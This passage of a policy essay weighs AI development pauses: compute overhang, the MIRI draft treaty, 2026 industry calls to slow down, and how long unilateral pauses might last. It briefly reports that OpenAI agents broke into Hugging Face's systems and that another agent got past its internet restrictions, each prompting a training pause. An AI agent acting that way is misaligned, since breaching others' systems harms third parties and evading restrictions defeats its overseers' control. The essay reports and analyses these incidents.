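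AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports no good example of this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest was the land speed record. It stood still from 1939 to 1947, when the Second World War diverted industry, and hardly rose until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once record-breakers put them in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, but it did not quite return to its earlier trend.

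AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields, and not all of them come back. A ban on a technology also reduces demand for its main input, so the input improves more slowly.

The last reason is weaker for AI now than when AI Impacts made its search in late 2023. Companies now use huge numbers of chips to run finished models, and the MIRI draft would let them continue. If the total computing power of the chips made each year kept growing about 2.5 times annually through a three-year pause, it would be about 16 times higher by the end. The first training runs after the pause could then be far larger than the last ones before it.

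A general search also cannot show much about a ban like this one, because few technologies have gone through a pause with a fixed end while their main input kept improving. The objection is therefore serious for a short pause on training alone. It is weaker against the MIRI draft, which bans research into better chips, lets the council limit chip production and ends only when researchers have shown they can control such systems.

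### Calls to slow down in 2026

The two plans try to limit supply, but in 2026 some AI companies and their staff also began to argue for less demand. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay.

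OpenAI also stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In September it paused training of its most capable models after another agent got past its internet restrictions, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported. These pauses are better evidence of restraint than an essay, because they delayed the company's work. But each followed a specific failure, and OpenAI described the second as lasting until it had better safeguards, which is different from agreeing to train smaller models.

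Each company's restraint depends on the others'. Semafor reported that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. The companies that called for pacing also stand to gain, because an agreed slowdown tends to preserve the leaders' advantage.

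The American government has shown little interest in a cap. President Trump promised in late September never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force.

If demand for computing power falls, chip orders should fall too. Before the September calls, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Lower spending plans for 2027 would be better evidence of a slowdown than any statement so far.

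Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. Voluntary restraint by two or three American companies would gain less time than either, unless the companies used it to persuade their own government and China's to join.
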